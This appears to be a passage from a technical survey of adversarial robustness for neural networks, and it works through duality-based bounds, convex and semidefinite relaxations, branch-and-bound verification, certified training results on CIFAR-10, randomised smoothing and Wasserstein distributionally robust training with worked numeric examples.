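| Fast rates | Loss strongly concave in $\delta$ | Impossible with ReLUs and cross-entropy |
| Low loss under the training attack | Extreme width | Far too narrow |
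| Few robust errors with two layers | Linearly separable data | Fails on photographs |
| Global optimum by convex training | One hidden layer, few patterns | Too deep |

The result for weakly convex losses comes closest to applying. A network with smooth activation functions meets its smoothness condition as long as the parameters stay bounded. (ReLUs can violate it, because $-\max(0,\theta)$ has a downward kink that adding a quadratic term cannot make convex.) The result also requires each attack to come very close to the maximum loss, and this condition is the one missing. If $\beta=100$, the error term $4\beta\eta$ allows a tolerance of 0.1 only if every attack comes within 0.000025 of the maximum. Showing that PGD has come that close would require an upper bound on the maximum loss.

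## Computable upper bounds on the worst-case loss

If an attack reaches a loss of 0.40 and a proof shows that no permitted perturbation can exceed 0.45, the attack's loss is within 0.05 of the maximum. Robust optimisation usually obtains such proofs through a safe approximation, which replaces a robust counterpart that is too hard to solve with an easier problem whose worst case is provably at least as bad. Any solution that satisfies the easier problem therefore also satisfies the original. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, point out that the classical methods assume a function that is either convex or concave in the uncertain data. A neural network is neither, so it needs different methods.

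### Turning the maximum into a minimum

Most of these recipes rest on duality. Suppose the inner problem is to maximise $c\cdot\delta$ subject to $A\delta\le b$. Take any vector $\lambda$ with non-negative entries and $A^\top\lambda=c$. Every permitted $\delta$ then satisfies

$$c\cdot\delta=\lambda\cdot A\delta\le\lambda\cdot b,$$

so $\lambda\cdot b$ is an upper bound on the maximum. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this bound smallest, and for linear programs the smallest bound equals the maximum.

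With $c=(2,-1)$ and changes of up to 0.3 per coordinate, the constraints are $\delta_1\le0.3$, $-\delta_1\le0.3$, $\delta_2\le0.3$ and $-\delta_2\le0.3$. The choice $\lambda=(3,1,0,1)$ meets the conditions and gives a bound of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The best choice, $(2,0,0,1)$, gives 0.9, which is the dual-norm value from the section on linear models.

Duality turns the min-max problem into a single minimisation over $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together. If the search over $\lambda$ stops early, the upper bound on the worst-case loss is looser but still valid, whereas stopping an attack early underestimates that loss.

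The same method gives an upper bound without convexity. To bound the maximum of $g(z)$ over a set $Z$ subject to $h(z)=0$, we can choose any multipliers $\nu$ and maximise $g(z)+\nu\cdot h(z)$ over $Z$ instead. The original maximiser is still in $Z$, and its value is unchanged because $h(z)=0$ there, so the new maximum is at least as large as the original. Without convexity, though, even the best $\nu$ may give a bound above the original maximum.

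For a classifier, the quantity to bound is the correct class's lead over each rival class $k$. If $\underline m_k$ is a proven lower bound on that lead over the whole perturbation set, the worst-case cross-entropy is at most

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_k e^{-\underline m_k}\Big).$$

With three classes, lower bounds of 1 and 2 on the correct class's leads over the other two give a worst-case cross-entropy loss of at most 0.41. If every lower bound $\underline m_k$ is positive, no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are proved to keep their correct label in this way.

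### Intervals and triangles

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that requires the least computation, finds a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and can each deviate by up to $r$, the outputs of $Wx+b$ have midpoints $Wc+b$ and can deviate by up to $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each output range gives the input range for the next layer.

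A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show what this loses:

$$f(x)=1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad -1\le x\le1.$$

The two ReLUs are separate units that compute the same function of $x$, so they cancel and $f$ is always 1. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range from 0 to 1, so its lower bound on $f$ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Reaching that bound would require the first unit to output 0 and the second to output 1 for the same $x$.

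The triangle relaxation keeps track of the input. If a ReLU's input $s$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $z$ satisfies

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge s,\qquad z\le\frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over that range. Since all the constraints are linear, a linear program can minimise the lead. In the example, the first unit is at least $\max(0,x)$ and the second is at most $(x+1)/2$. The second can exceed the first by the most at $x=0$, where the first can be 0 and the second 0.5, so the lower bound on $f$ is 0.5.

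The triangle needs $l$ and $u$ for each unit, and finding the best values takes two linear programs per unit. For a network with thousands of units, that means solving thousands of linear programs for a single image.

### Wong and Kolter's dual network

In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter avoided the linear programs by working with the dual, where any feasible point will do. Their bound is easiest to understand as a substitution that runs backwards through the network. Start from the lead as a linear function of the last hidden layer. Where a unit has a negative coefficient, replace its ReLU with the upper line of the triangle. Where the coefficient is positive, replace it with a line $\alpha s$ below the ReLU, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both replacements can only lower the total. Repeating this for each earlier layer gives a linear function of the input, $a\cdot x+c$, and the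 dual norm finishes the job:

$$\text{lead}\ \ge\ a\cdot x+c-\varepsilon\|a\|_*.$$

The calculation resembles the backward pass that computes gradients, which is why Wong and Kolter called it a dual network. In the example it gives

$$f(x)\ge1+\alpha x-\tfrac{x+1}2=\tfrac12+\big(\alpha-\tfrac12\big)x,$$

and the minimum over $x$ is $0.5-|\alpha-0.5|$. Every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Slopes of 0 and 1 give 0, no better than intervals, and a slope of 0.5 gives 0.5, the same as the linear program. Wong and Kolter's fixed rule, $\alpha=u/(u-l)$, happens to pick 0.5 here. More recent software improves the slopes by gradient ascent.

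### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

No choice of lines gives a tighter bound than 0.5 in this example. Any convex set that contains the ReLU's graph also contains the triangle, so at $x=0$ it allows an output of either 0 or 0.5. A relaxation that handles the units one at a time therefore lets the first unit take one of these values while the second takes the other.

Hadi Salman and colleagues examined this limit in 2019. They brought the known methods of this type into one framework, in which the linear program from the triangle relaxation gives the best possible bound, and then solved that program exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between PGD and the bounds from faster methods. The relaxation itself was therefore too loose for better solvers to help much.

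Semidefinite relaxations can get past the limit by constraining pairs of units. The output $z$ of a ReLU with input $s$ is determined by $z\ge0$, $z\ge s$ and $z(z-s)=0$. For two units with outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ and a shared network input $x$, let $P$ be the matrix of all pairwise products of $1$, $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, where the entry $P[ab]$ represents the product $ab$. The ReLU constraints are linear in the entries of $P$. The only difficult requirement is that these entries are products of four numbers, and the relaxation replaces it with the weaker condition that $w^\top Pw\ge0$ for every vector $w$.

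On its own this still gives 0.5 in the example. But $z_1(z_2-x)\ge0$ and $z_2(z_1-x)\ge0$ are also true, because every factor is non-negative. Adding them gives

$$P[z_1z_2]\ge P[xz_1]=P[z_1^2],\qquad P[z_1z_2]\ge P[xz_2]=P[z_2^2],$$

so $P[z_1^2]+P[z_2^2]-2P[z_1z_2]$ is at most 0. That expression is $w^\top Pw$ for $w=(0,0,1,-1)$, so it cannot be negative either. It must be zero, which forces $z_1=z_2$ and recovers the true minimum of 1.

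The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every input and hidden unit. For the 4,804-ReLU MNIST network in the earlier comparison with exact solvers, it would have over 30 million entries for each image. An early semidefinite bound by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues was also restricted to two-layer networks, as Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues note.

### A proven bound and an approximate one

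Bertsimas and colleagues object to layer-by-layer relaxations because the error from each layer carries over to the next. They propose two methods that expand the whole network at once, but only one gives a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The approximate method, aRUB, replaces each lead with its linear approximation at the unperturbed input and subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. Because aRUB linearises the scores instead of the loss, it avoids the error that a flat hinge loss caused in the section on linear models. But it still ignores the remainder of the linear approximation. If the lead is $1-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ and $x$ can vary between −1 and 1, the gradient at 0 is zero and aRUB gives a worst lead of 1. But at $x=1$ the lead is −1, so the classifier is wrong.

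RUB, the method whose bound is proven, splits each layer into a convex part and a concave part. A concave function lies below its tangents, so replacing the concave part with a tangent gives a convex upper bound on the whole expression. A convex function reaches its maximum over a flat-sided set at a corner, so the bound needs to be checked only at the corners. RUB limits the sum of the absolute changes because that set has only two corners per input value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, while the cube allowed by a limit on each pixel has $2^{3072}$. In the paper's experiments on tabular and image data, RUB was the most robust method for large perturbations, and aRUB matched the best existing methods for small ones. RUB's guarantee covers the per-pixel limits used in most of the literature only if the limit on the sum is large enough for its set to contain the whole cube.

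### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into cases removes the gap without a new relaxation. In the two-unit example, both ReLUs are off when $x\le0$ and both are on when $x\ge0$. The problem is linear in each case and the bound is exactly 1 in both, so the smaller of the two bounds is also 1.

Branch and bound applies this to larger networks. A verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be on or off and computes a new bound for each case. It keeps splitting any case without a positive bound until every case has one or it finds an adversarial example. The procedure always ends, although each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

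Each case comes with an extra condition, such as $s(x)\ge0$ for a ReLU that is on. Duality handles it with one more multiplier $\beta\ge0$:

$$\min_{s(x)\ge0}m(x)\ \ge\ \min_x\big[m(x)-\beta\,s(x)\big].$$

The verifier α,β-CROWN, named after the slopes $\alpha$ and this multiplier, optimises both and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics card.

α,β-CROWN also won the latest edition of the field's annual competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its two developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Tools gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The previous year, eight teams took part and there were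 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

These totals make verification look easier than it is, because many of the benchmarks use small networks or few uncertain inputs. One of the harder benchmarks contains 60 problems from image classifiers trained to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the images safe, found adversarial examples for 11 and left 22 unsettled. However, the organisers had included 18 of the 60 problems because the same tool had previously failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds.

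The competition also included a deliberately simple tool that runs PGD and then tries a bound without branching. On these 60 problems it proved nothing, but it found 11 adversarial examples, as many as any other tool. On a different benchmark, whose designers had planted adversarial examples that PGD would struggle to find, the simple tool found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. PGD's success on ordinary networks is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on networks built to defeat it.

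Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. This is partly because proofs assume exact arithmetic while networks run with rounding errors, so an input very close to the decision boundary may be classified differently on different computers.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Certified training replaces the worst-case loss with an upper bound and minimises that bound over the parameters. The relaxation-trained MNIST networks in the earlier comparison used this method. With interval bounds, there is no inner maximisation because the bound is an explicit function of the parameters. Its gradient therefore does not depend on an attack or on Danskin's theorem.

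In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently does worse than training with intervals, although one would expect tighter bounds to give better networks. They cite two explanations from earlier work.

Tighter relaxations can make the training loss discontinuous. A common rule sets the lower slope $\alpha$ to 1 if $u>-l$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, this rule gives a slope of 0 and a lower bound of 0 at $b=-0.01$, but a slope of 1 and a lower bound of −0.99 at $b=0.01$. Changing $b$ by 0.02 therefore moves the bound by almost 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

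The second explanation is that training changes the network as well as the bound. If the two-unit example has an adjustable weight, $f(x)=1+a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $a>0$, the interval bound is $1-a$ and the triangle bound is $1-a/2$. Training on either bound pushes $a$ towards zero, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is twice as large for the interval bound. At $a=0$ the function is the same as before, but even the interval bound is exact. Certification depends on how tight the bound is on the trained network, and interval training produces networks in which few large terms cancel.

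This restricts which functions a network can learn, so pure interval training loses a lot of clean accuracy. Recent methods therefore combine attacks with interval bounds. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss under PGD, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the interval bound, which overestimates it. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD term with one that pulls the network's output on attacked images towards the output of an adversarially trained "teacher" on clean ones. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around the perturbation that PGD finds, rather than over the whole ball. None of these training losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes entirely from a verifier that checks the trained network.

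### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives percentages of the CIFAR-10 test set. The figures are from Melis and colleagues, except the competition networks row, which is from Ladner and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
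| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.5 | 66.0 | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

Mixing in attacks raised certified accuracy by about ten points at 2/255 but has barely helped at 8/255. At 8/255, the best ReLU network in the table is half a point above plain intervals, a gap equal to the standard error of such percentages on 10,000 images.

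SortNet does much better at the larger limit because it uses a different kind of network, whose layers guarantee that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. The top score's lead over any other can then shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so one ordinary evaluation is enough to certify an image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the paper behind CC-Dist, calls such methods the unquestioned state of the art at 8/255 and omits that setting from its comparison of recent progress.

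Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, doubt that the small differences between methods mean much. They gave each method the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and compared the best available combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, plain interval training was among the best methods for anyone who wanted higher clean accuracy, and progress at this limit had stalled. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were always worse, so published certified accuracies probably overstate how many new images a verifier could certify. (The proofs for the test images themselves remain valid.)

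Verification is also slow. Checking the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and did not change which networks ranked highest.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

A network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues report both figures for AD-CERT networks and for their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture.

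| Data and limit | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | None of 10 images |
| | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | None of 10 images |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | None of 10 images |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

On MNIST, the certified network's lower bound on robust accuracy (94.0%) is above the teacher's upper bound (93.8%). The certified network is therefore more robust on these test images, and no future attack can change that result.

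On CIFAR-10 it is unknown whether the teacher or the certified network is more robust. The teacher at 2/255 withstands AutoAttack on 72.4% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, then with 95% confidence the verifier could certify at most 26% of images in that time. The teacher could be more robust than the certified network but hard to verify, or it could have many adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. Adversarial training does nothing to keep bounds tight, and loose bounds also slowed the exact solver on the PGD-trained MNIST network in the earlier comparison.

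For the competition networks, the gap between certified and true robust accuracy is at most the share of images whose proofs did not finish. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of images for the standard network at 2/255 and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network may well be more robust, despite its lower certified accuracy.

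At 8/255 the standard network's range is only 35.5% to 36.8%, so a better verifier could add at most 1.3 percentage points. The low certified accuracy therefore reflects the network that certified training produced. Adversarially trained networks without certificates have scored above 70% under AutoAttack at this limit, about twice as high, but it is an open question how much of that difference is real robustness.

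### Certificates for an averaged classifier

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether. It defines a new classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the network gives that label with probability $p>\tfrac12$, the averaged classifier returns the same label for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

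$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. Of all the classifiers that give the label with probability $p$ at the original input, the one that loses the most probability when the input moves is a linear one. Its probability falls to one half after exactly this distance.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Because $p$ has to be estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. It also covers only the averaged classifier, so the underlying network may still have adversarial examples close to the same image.

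Smoothing works for networks far too large for branch and bound, but its Euclidean guarantee transfers poorly to per-pixel limits. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.43, which the certificate above covers. Changing them by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. With the same noise, certifying that length would require the network to give a different label on at most about two noisy copies in a trillion. Stronger noise relaxes this requirement but makes the images harder to classify.

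## Worst cases over probability distributions

Whereas the guarantees so far assume a limit on how far each input may move, distributionally robust optimisation limits how far the whole distribution of inputs may move and lets the adversary divide that movement among them. Its central theorem applies to deep networks under almost no conditions. For small enough perturbations of a smooth network, the theorem also leads to an attack that provably comes close to the maximum, a guarantee that PGD lacks.

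### The cost of moving a distribution

Moving probability from place to place turns one distribution into another, and the *Wasserstein distance* is the least average cost of doing so. Let the cost of moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ be half the squared distance, $c(x',x)=\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2$. Suppose $Q$ has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, while $P$ has half at 1 and half at 2. Shifting everything by 1 costs 0.5 on average. Leaving the half at 1 alone and moving the other half from 0 to 2 costs 0.5 × 2 = 1. The shift is the cheapest plan, so the distance is 0.5. In general,

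$$W(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\ \mathbb E_{(x',x)\sim\pi}\big[c(x',x)\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans that start from $Q$ and end at $P$.

Ordinary adversarial training fits this framework if we bound the largest movement in the transport plan instead of the average transport cost. When no input may move farther than $\varepsilon$, the adversary maximises the expected loss by moving each input to the point in its $\varepsilon$-ball where the loss is highest. The expected loss is then the average of these maxima, which is the usual adversarial training objective.

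A bound on the average lets the adversary move some inputs less and others further. Take ten inputs, four of them 0.4 from the decision boundary and six of them 2 away. If each may move by at most 0.3, the adversary can't cause any errors. Suppose instead that the bound applies to the average of half the squared distance moved, and is set at $\tfrac12\times0.3^2=0.045$. The total allowed for the ten inputs is then 0.45. Moving the four close ones to the boundary uses 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. The remaining 0.13 is enough to move 6.5% of the probability of one distant input, since a transport plan may split an input's probability between several destinations. The error rate rises from zero to about 41%.

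Any attack that moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$ has an average transport cost of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. An upper bound on the loss over all distributions within that Wasserstein distance is therefore also an upper bound on the ordinary worst-case loss, though it may be loose.

### The duality theorem

Searching over every distribution near $Q$ looks much harder than searching for one perturbation per input. A duality theorem reduces it to exactly that search, plus the choice of a single number. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy, and Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt proved versions of it in 2015 and 2016. In the form that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use, and leaving out the label because it stays fixed, it reads

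$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P\big[L(\theta,x)\big]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_Q\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta,x)\big]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta,x)=\sup_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x')-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big].$$

The number $\gamma$ is the price of movement. The theorem requires the loss and the cost to be continuous and $\rho$ to be positive, and $Q$ can be any distribution, including a finite training set. The loss doesn't have to be concave, convex or even smooth, so a ReLU network with cross-entropy qualifies. (Forbidding changes of label makes some moves infinitely expensive, which needs a small modification.)

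One half of the proof takes a line. For any plan with an average cost of at most $\rho$ and any price $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb E[L(\theta,x')]=\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,x')-\gamma c(x',x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[c(x',x)]\le\mathbb E_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta,x)]+\gamma\rho.$$

Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound. The best multiplier makes the bound exact because the expected loss and the expected transport cost are both linear in the plan. The loss need not be concave, because the plan can split probability between points, as the randomising adversary does in the game $(t-d)^2$.

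For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the theorem recovers the norm penalty if $\gamma$ multiplies the distance moved instead of half its square. Moving an input by $s$ raises its hinge loss by at most $s\|w\|_*$, so when $\gamma \geq \|w\|_*$ the adversary gains nothing by moving it, and $\phi_\gamma$ is the unperturbed loss. When $\gamma < \|w\|_*$, the gain grows without bound as the input moves farther, so $\phi_\gamma$ is infinite. The best $\gamma$ is therefore $\|w\|_*$, and the worst-case expected loss is the average hinge loss plus $\rho\|w\|_*$.

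Unlike the result of Xu and colleagues, this also holds for separable data. In the earlier example with $w=(2,-1)$, a margin of 1.5 and a limit of 0.3 per coordinate, the true worst-case hinge loss was 0.4 and the penalty formula gave 0.9. The distributional adversary can nearly reach 0.9 by moving 1% of the probability by 30 per coordinate. The margin for that 1% becomes 1.5 − 90 = −88.5 and its loss 89.5, so the average loss is 0.895. Pixel values in an image cannot change that much, so the distributional worst case is too pessimistic here.

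Sinha and colleagues note that this kind of conversion into a penalty works only for a limited class of convex losses. For a network, one still has to compute $\phi_\gamma$, which is NP-hard with ReLUs.

### A price that makes the attack easy

Sinha and colleagues gave up on a prescribed budget $\rho$. They fix $\gamma$ instead and minimise $F(\theta)=\mathbb E_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta,x)]$.

The inner problem is easy to solve if $\gamma$ is large enough. Suppose the loss's gradient with respect to the input changes by at most $\kappa$ times the distance moved. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $\kappa$, while the penalty term curves downwards at a rate of $\gamma$. If $\gamma>\kappa$, their sum is strongly concave, with a downward curvature of at least $\gamma-\kappa$, so it has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds.

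For the loss $d+2d^2$, where $d$ is the perturbation of a single number, the upward curvature is 4 everywhere. The adversary maximises

$$d+2d^2-\frac{\gamma}{2}d^2=d-\frac{\gamma-4}{2}d^2.$$

For $\gamma>4$ the best perturbation is $1/(\gamma-4)$ and $\phi_\gamma=1/(2(\gamma-4))$. At $\gamma=4$ the expression is $d$, and below 4 it curves upwards, so in both cases the adversary can increase it without limit and no best perturbation exists.

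| Price $\gamma$ | Best perturbation | Movement cost $d^2/2$ | Loss there | $\phi_\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4.1 | 10 | 50 | 210 | 5 |
| 4 or less | None | | | Infinite |

Strong concavity also removes the trouble with ties in Danskin's theorem, because there is only one maximiser, $x^*$. Suppose that for a fixed input the parameter gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the parameters move, and that $K$ plays the same role for the two mixed cases (the parameter gradient as the input moves, and the input gradient as the parameters move). As in the earlier results for strongly concave problems, the gradient of $F$ then changes at a bounded rate, here at most

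$$M=\beta+\frac{K^2}{\gamma-\kappa}.$$

An attack that stops within $\eta$ of the maximum is at a squared distance of at most $2\eta/(\gamma-\kappa)$ from $x^*$. Its parameter gradient $g$ therefore has a squared error of at most $2K^2\eta/(\gamma-\kappa)$. A training step of size $1/M$ gives

$$F\big(\theta-\tfrac1Mg\big)\le F(\theta)-\tfrac1{2M}\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2+\tfrac1{2M}\|g-\nabla F(\theta)\|^2,$$

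and adding this up over $T$ steps shows that the average of $\|\nabla F\|^2$ is at most

$$\frac{2M\Delta}{T}+\frac{2K^2\eta}{\gamma-\kappa},$$

where $\Delta$ is the initial value of $F$ minus its minimum. With one random example per step, the theorem of Sinha and colleagues replaces the first term by $\sigma\sqrt{8M\Delta/T}$, where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the gradient. This is the usual rate for ordinary training.

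Gradient ascent makes the error term small here, whereas nobody could show that PGD does this for the similar term in the general result for weakly convex losses. If $\gamma=2\kappa$, a suitable step size reduces the remaining gap by at least a third at every step, so 15 steps leave at most about 0.2% of the original gap. Training still ends only near a stationary point of $F$, and that point may be poor.

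### Why the network has to be smooth and the perturbations small

No penalty weight $\gamma$ makes the inner problem concave for every input of a ReLU network. Take the loss $\max(0,x')$, an input at −0.04 and $\gamma = 10$. Moving to 0.06 raises the loss from 0 to 0.06 and incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, so the objective increases by 0.01. But the gradient at −0.04 is zero, so gradient ascent stays there. Increasing $\gamma$ shrinks the region with this problem to inputs within $1/(2\gamma)$ of the kink, but does not eliminate it. Sinha and colleagues therefore used exponential linear units (ELUs), which equal $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x-1$ for negative ones. The two pieces have the same slope where they meet, and the curvature never exceeds 1.

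The slope of the loss equals $\gamma\|x^*-x\|$ at the best perturbation. If the slope never exceeds $G$, the adversary moves an input by at most $G/\gamma$, which is less than $G/\kappa$. For a loss with slopes up to 1 and curvature up to 100, the guarantee therefore covers only perturbations shorter than 0.01. This limit does not apply to the example $d+2d^2$ because its slope grows without bound.

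The convergence theorem doesn't cover a penalty based on the maximum norm, which corresponds to the per-pixel limits that most of the literature uses. The squared maximum norm of $(0.3,d)$ is 0.09 for every $d$ between −0.3 and 0.3, so a penalty on it adds no downward curvature as $d$ varies over that range.

### The certificate

The inequality in the duality proof holds for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$ bounds the worst-case loss for every budget $\rho$, not just the one reached in training. In the example, a budget of 0.125 allows a perturbation of 0.5 and a loss of 1. Setting $\gamma = 6$ gives the exact bound, 6 × 0.125 + 0.25 = 1, while $\gamma = 5$ and $\gamma = 14$ give valid but looser bounds of 1.125 and 1.8. In general, the bound is tight when $\rho$ equals the average movement cost that the adversary chooses at that $\gamma$.

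Applied to test inputs, the bound needs no assumption about where they came from. It even works for one input at a time. If $\gamma\varepsilon^2/2+\phi_\gamma(\theta,x)$ is below $\ln2$, no perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$ can change the label. (For the distribution behind the test set, the certificate needs an extra statistical term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for practical use in deep networks.)

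All this assumes that the attack has found the true $\phi_\gamma$, which requires $\gamma$ to exceed the curvature at every point the adversary might reach. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ELUs and report that the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They suggest an approximate check that computes second derivatives at the training inputs, but this can't rule out higher curvature a short distance away. The certificate they plotted for MNIST also omits the statistical term, so it is good evidence of robustness but not quite a proof.

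### What the experiments found

The clearest experiment used points in a plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside. A tiny ELU network, trained with a penalty that made the inner problem strongly concave on the training data, learned a nearly symmetrical boundary. Its certificate was almost tight near the budget reached in training. The same method with ReLUs produced a lopsided boundary.

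On MNIST, every method kept at least 99% accuracy on clean digits. Against small PGD attacks, Sinha and colleagues' network made fewer errors than those trained with FGSM or PGD, even when the attack used the maximum norm. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

When the penalty on perturbations was halved, the inner objective lost its strong concavity for more than 10% of the images. The network also did worse than its competitors under large perturbations, especially in the maximum norm. Sinha and colleagues say that in that range their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

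They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart while an adversary disturbed the next state and incurred a penalty for doing so. With a pole of twice the usual mass, an ordinary controller kept the pole up for an average of 150 steps out of a possible 400, and the robust controller kept it up for 334. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 190 and 398.5.

### Sampling perturbations instead of searching for them

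Robey, Chamon and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, presented at NeurIPS 2021, keep the fixed perturbation set but also let the adversary choose a distribution. They start from the version of the min-max problem with a ceiling $t$ on each example's loss and one constraint for every permitted perturbation. If each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda(\delta)\ge0$, the Lagrangian for one example is

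$$t+\int_S\lambda(\delta)\big(L(\theta,x+\delta)-t\big)\,d\delta.$$

Minimising over $t$ gives minus infinity unless the multipliers integrate to 1, so they must form a probability density. The remaining objective is the expected loss when $\delta$ is drawn from that density. The adversary's problem is now linear in $\lambda$, however complicated the network is.

Robey and colleagues conclude that training doesn't need the worst perturbation, only samples from the best density. They give its form as

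$$\lambda^*(\delta)=\frac{\max(0,\,L(\theta,x+\delta)-\mu)}{s},$$

where $s$ makes the total probability 1. The higher the cut-off $\mu$, the more the density concentrates on high losses.

The conclusion is too strong, because often no best density exists. For example, the loss $1-|\delta|$ for $\delta$ between −1 and 1 has a maximum of 1 at $\delta=0$. The formula gives an expected loss of 0.67 at $\mu=0$ and 0.967 at $\mu=0.9$. The expected loss approaches 1 only as the density shrinks to a spike at $\delta=0$, and sampling from that spike is the same as finding the worst perturbation. A density can attain the maximum only if the loss reaches it on a region of positive volume.

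In practice the algorithm, DALE, is designed to sample from the density at $\mu=0$, which is proportional to the loss. In high dimensions, exact samples from this density make very weak attacks. For the linear MNIST classifier with weights of ±0.05 and a score of 2, they would lower the score by about 0.006 on average with the logistic loss, compared with 3.92 for the worst perturbation. But DALE doesn't sample exactly. It runs PGD with random noise added to the gradient before taking its sign, so its strength as an attack probably comes from the gradient steps.

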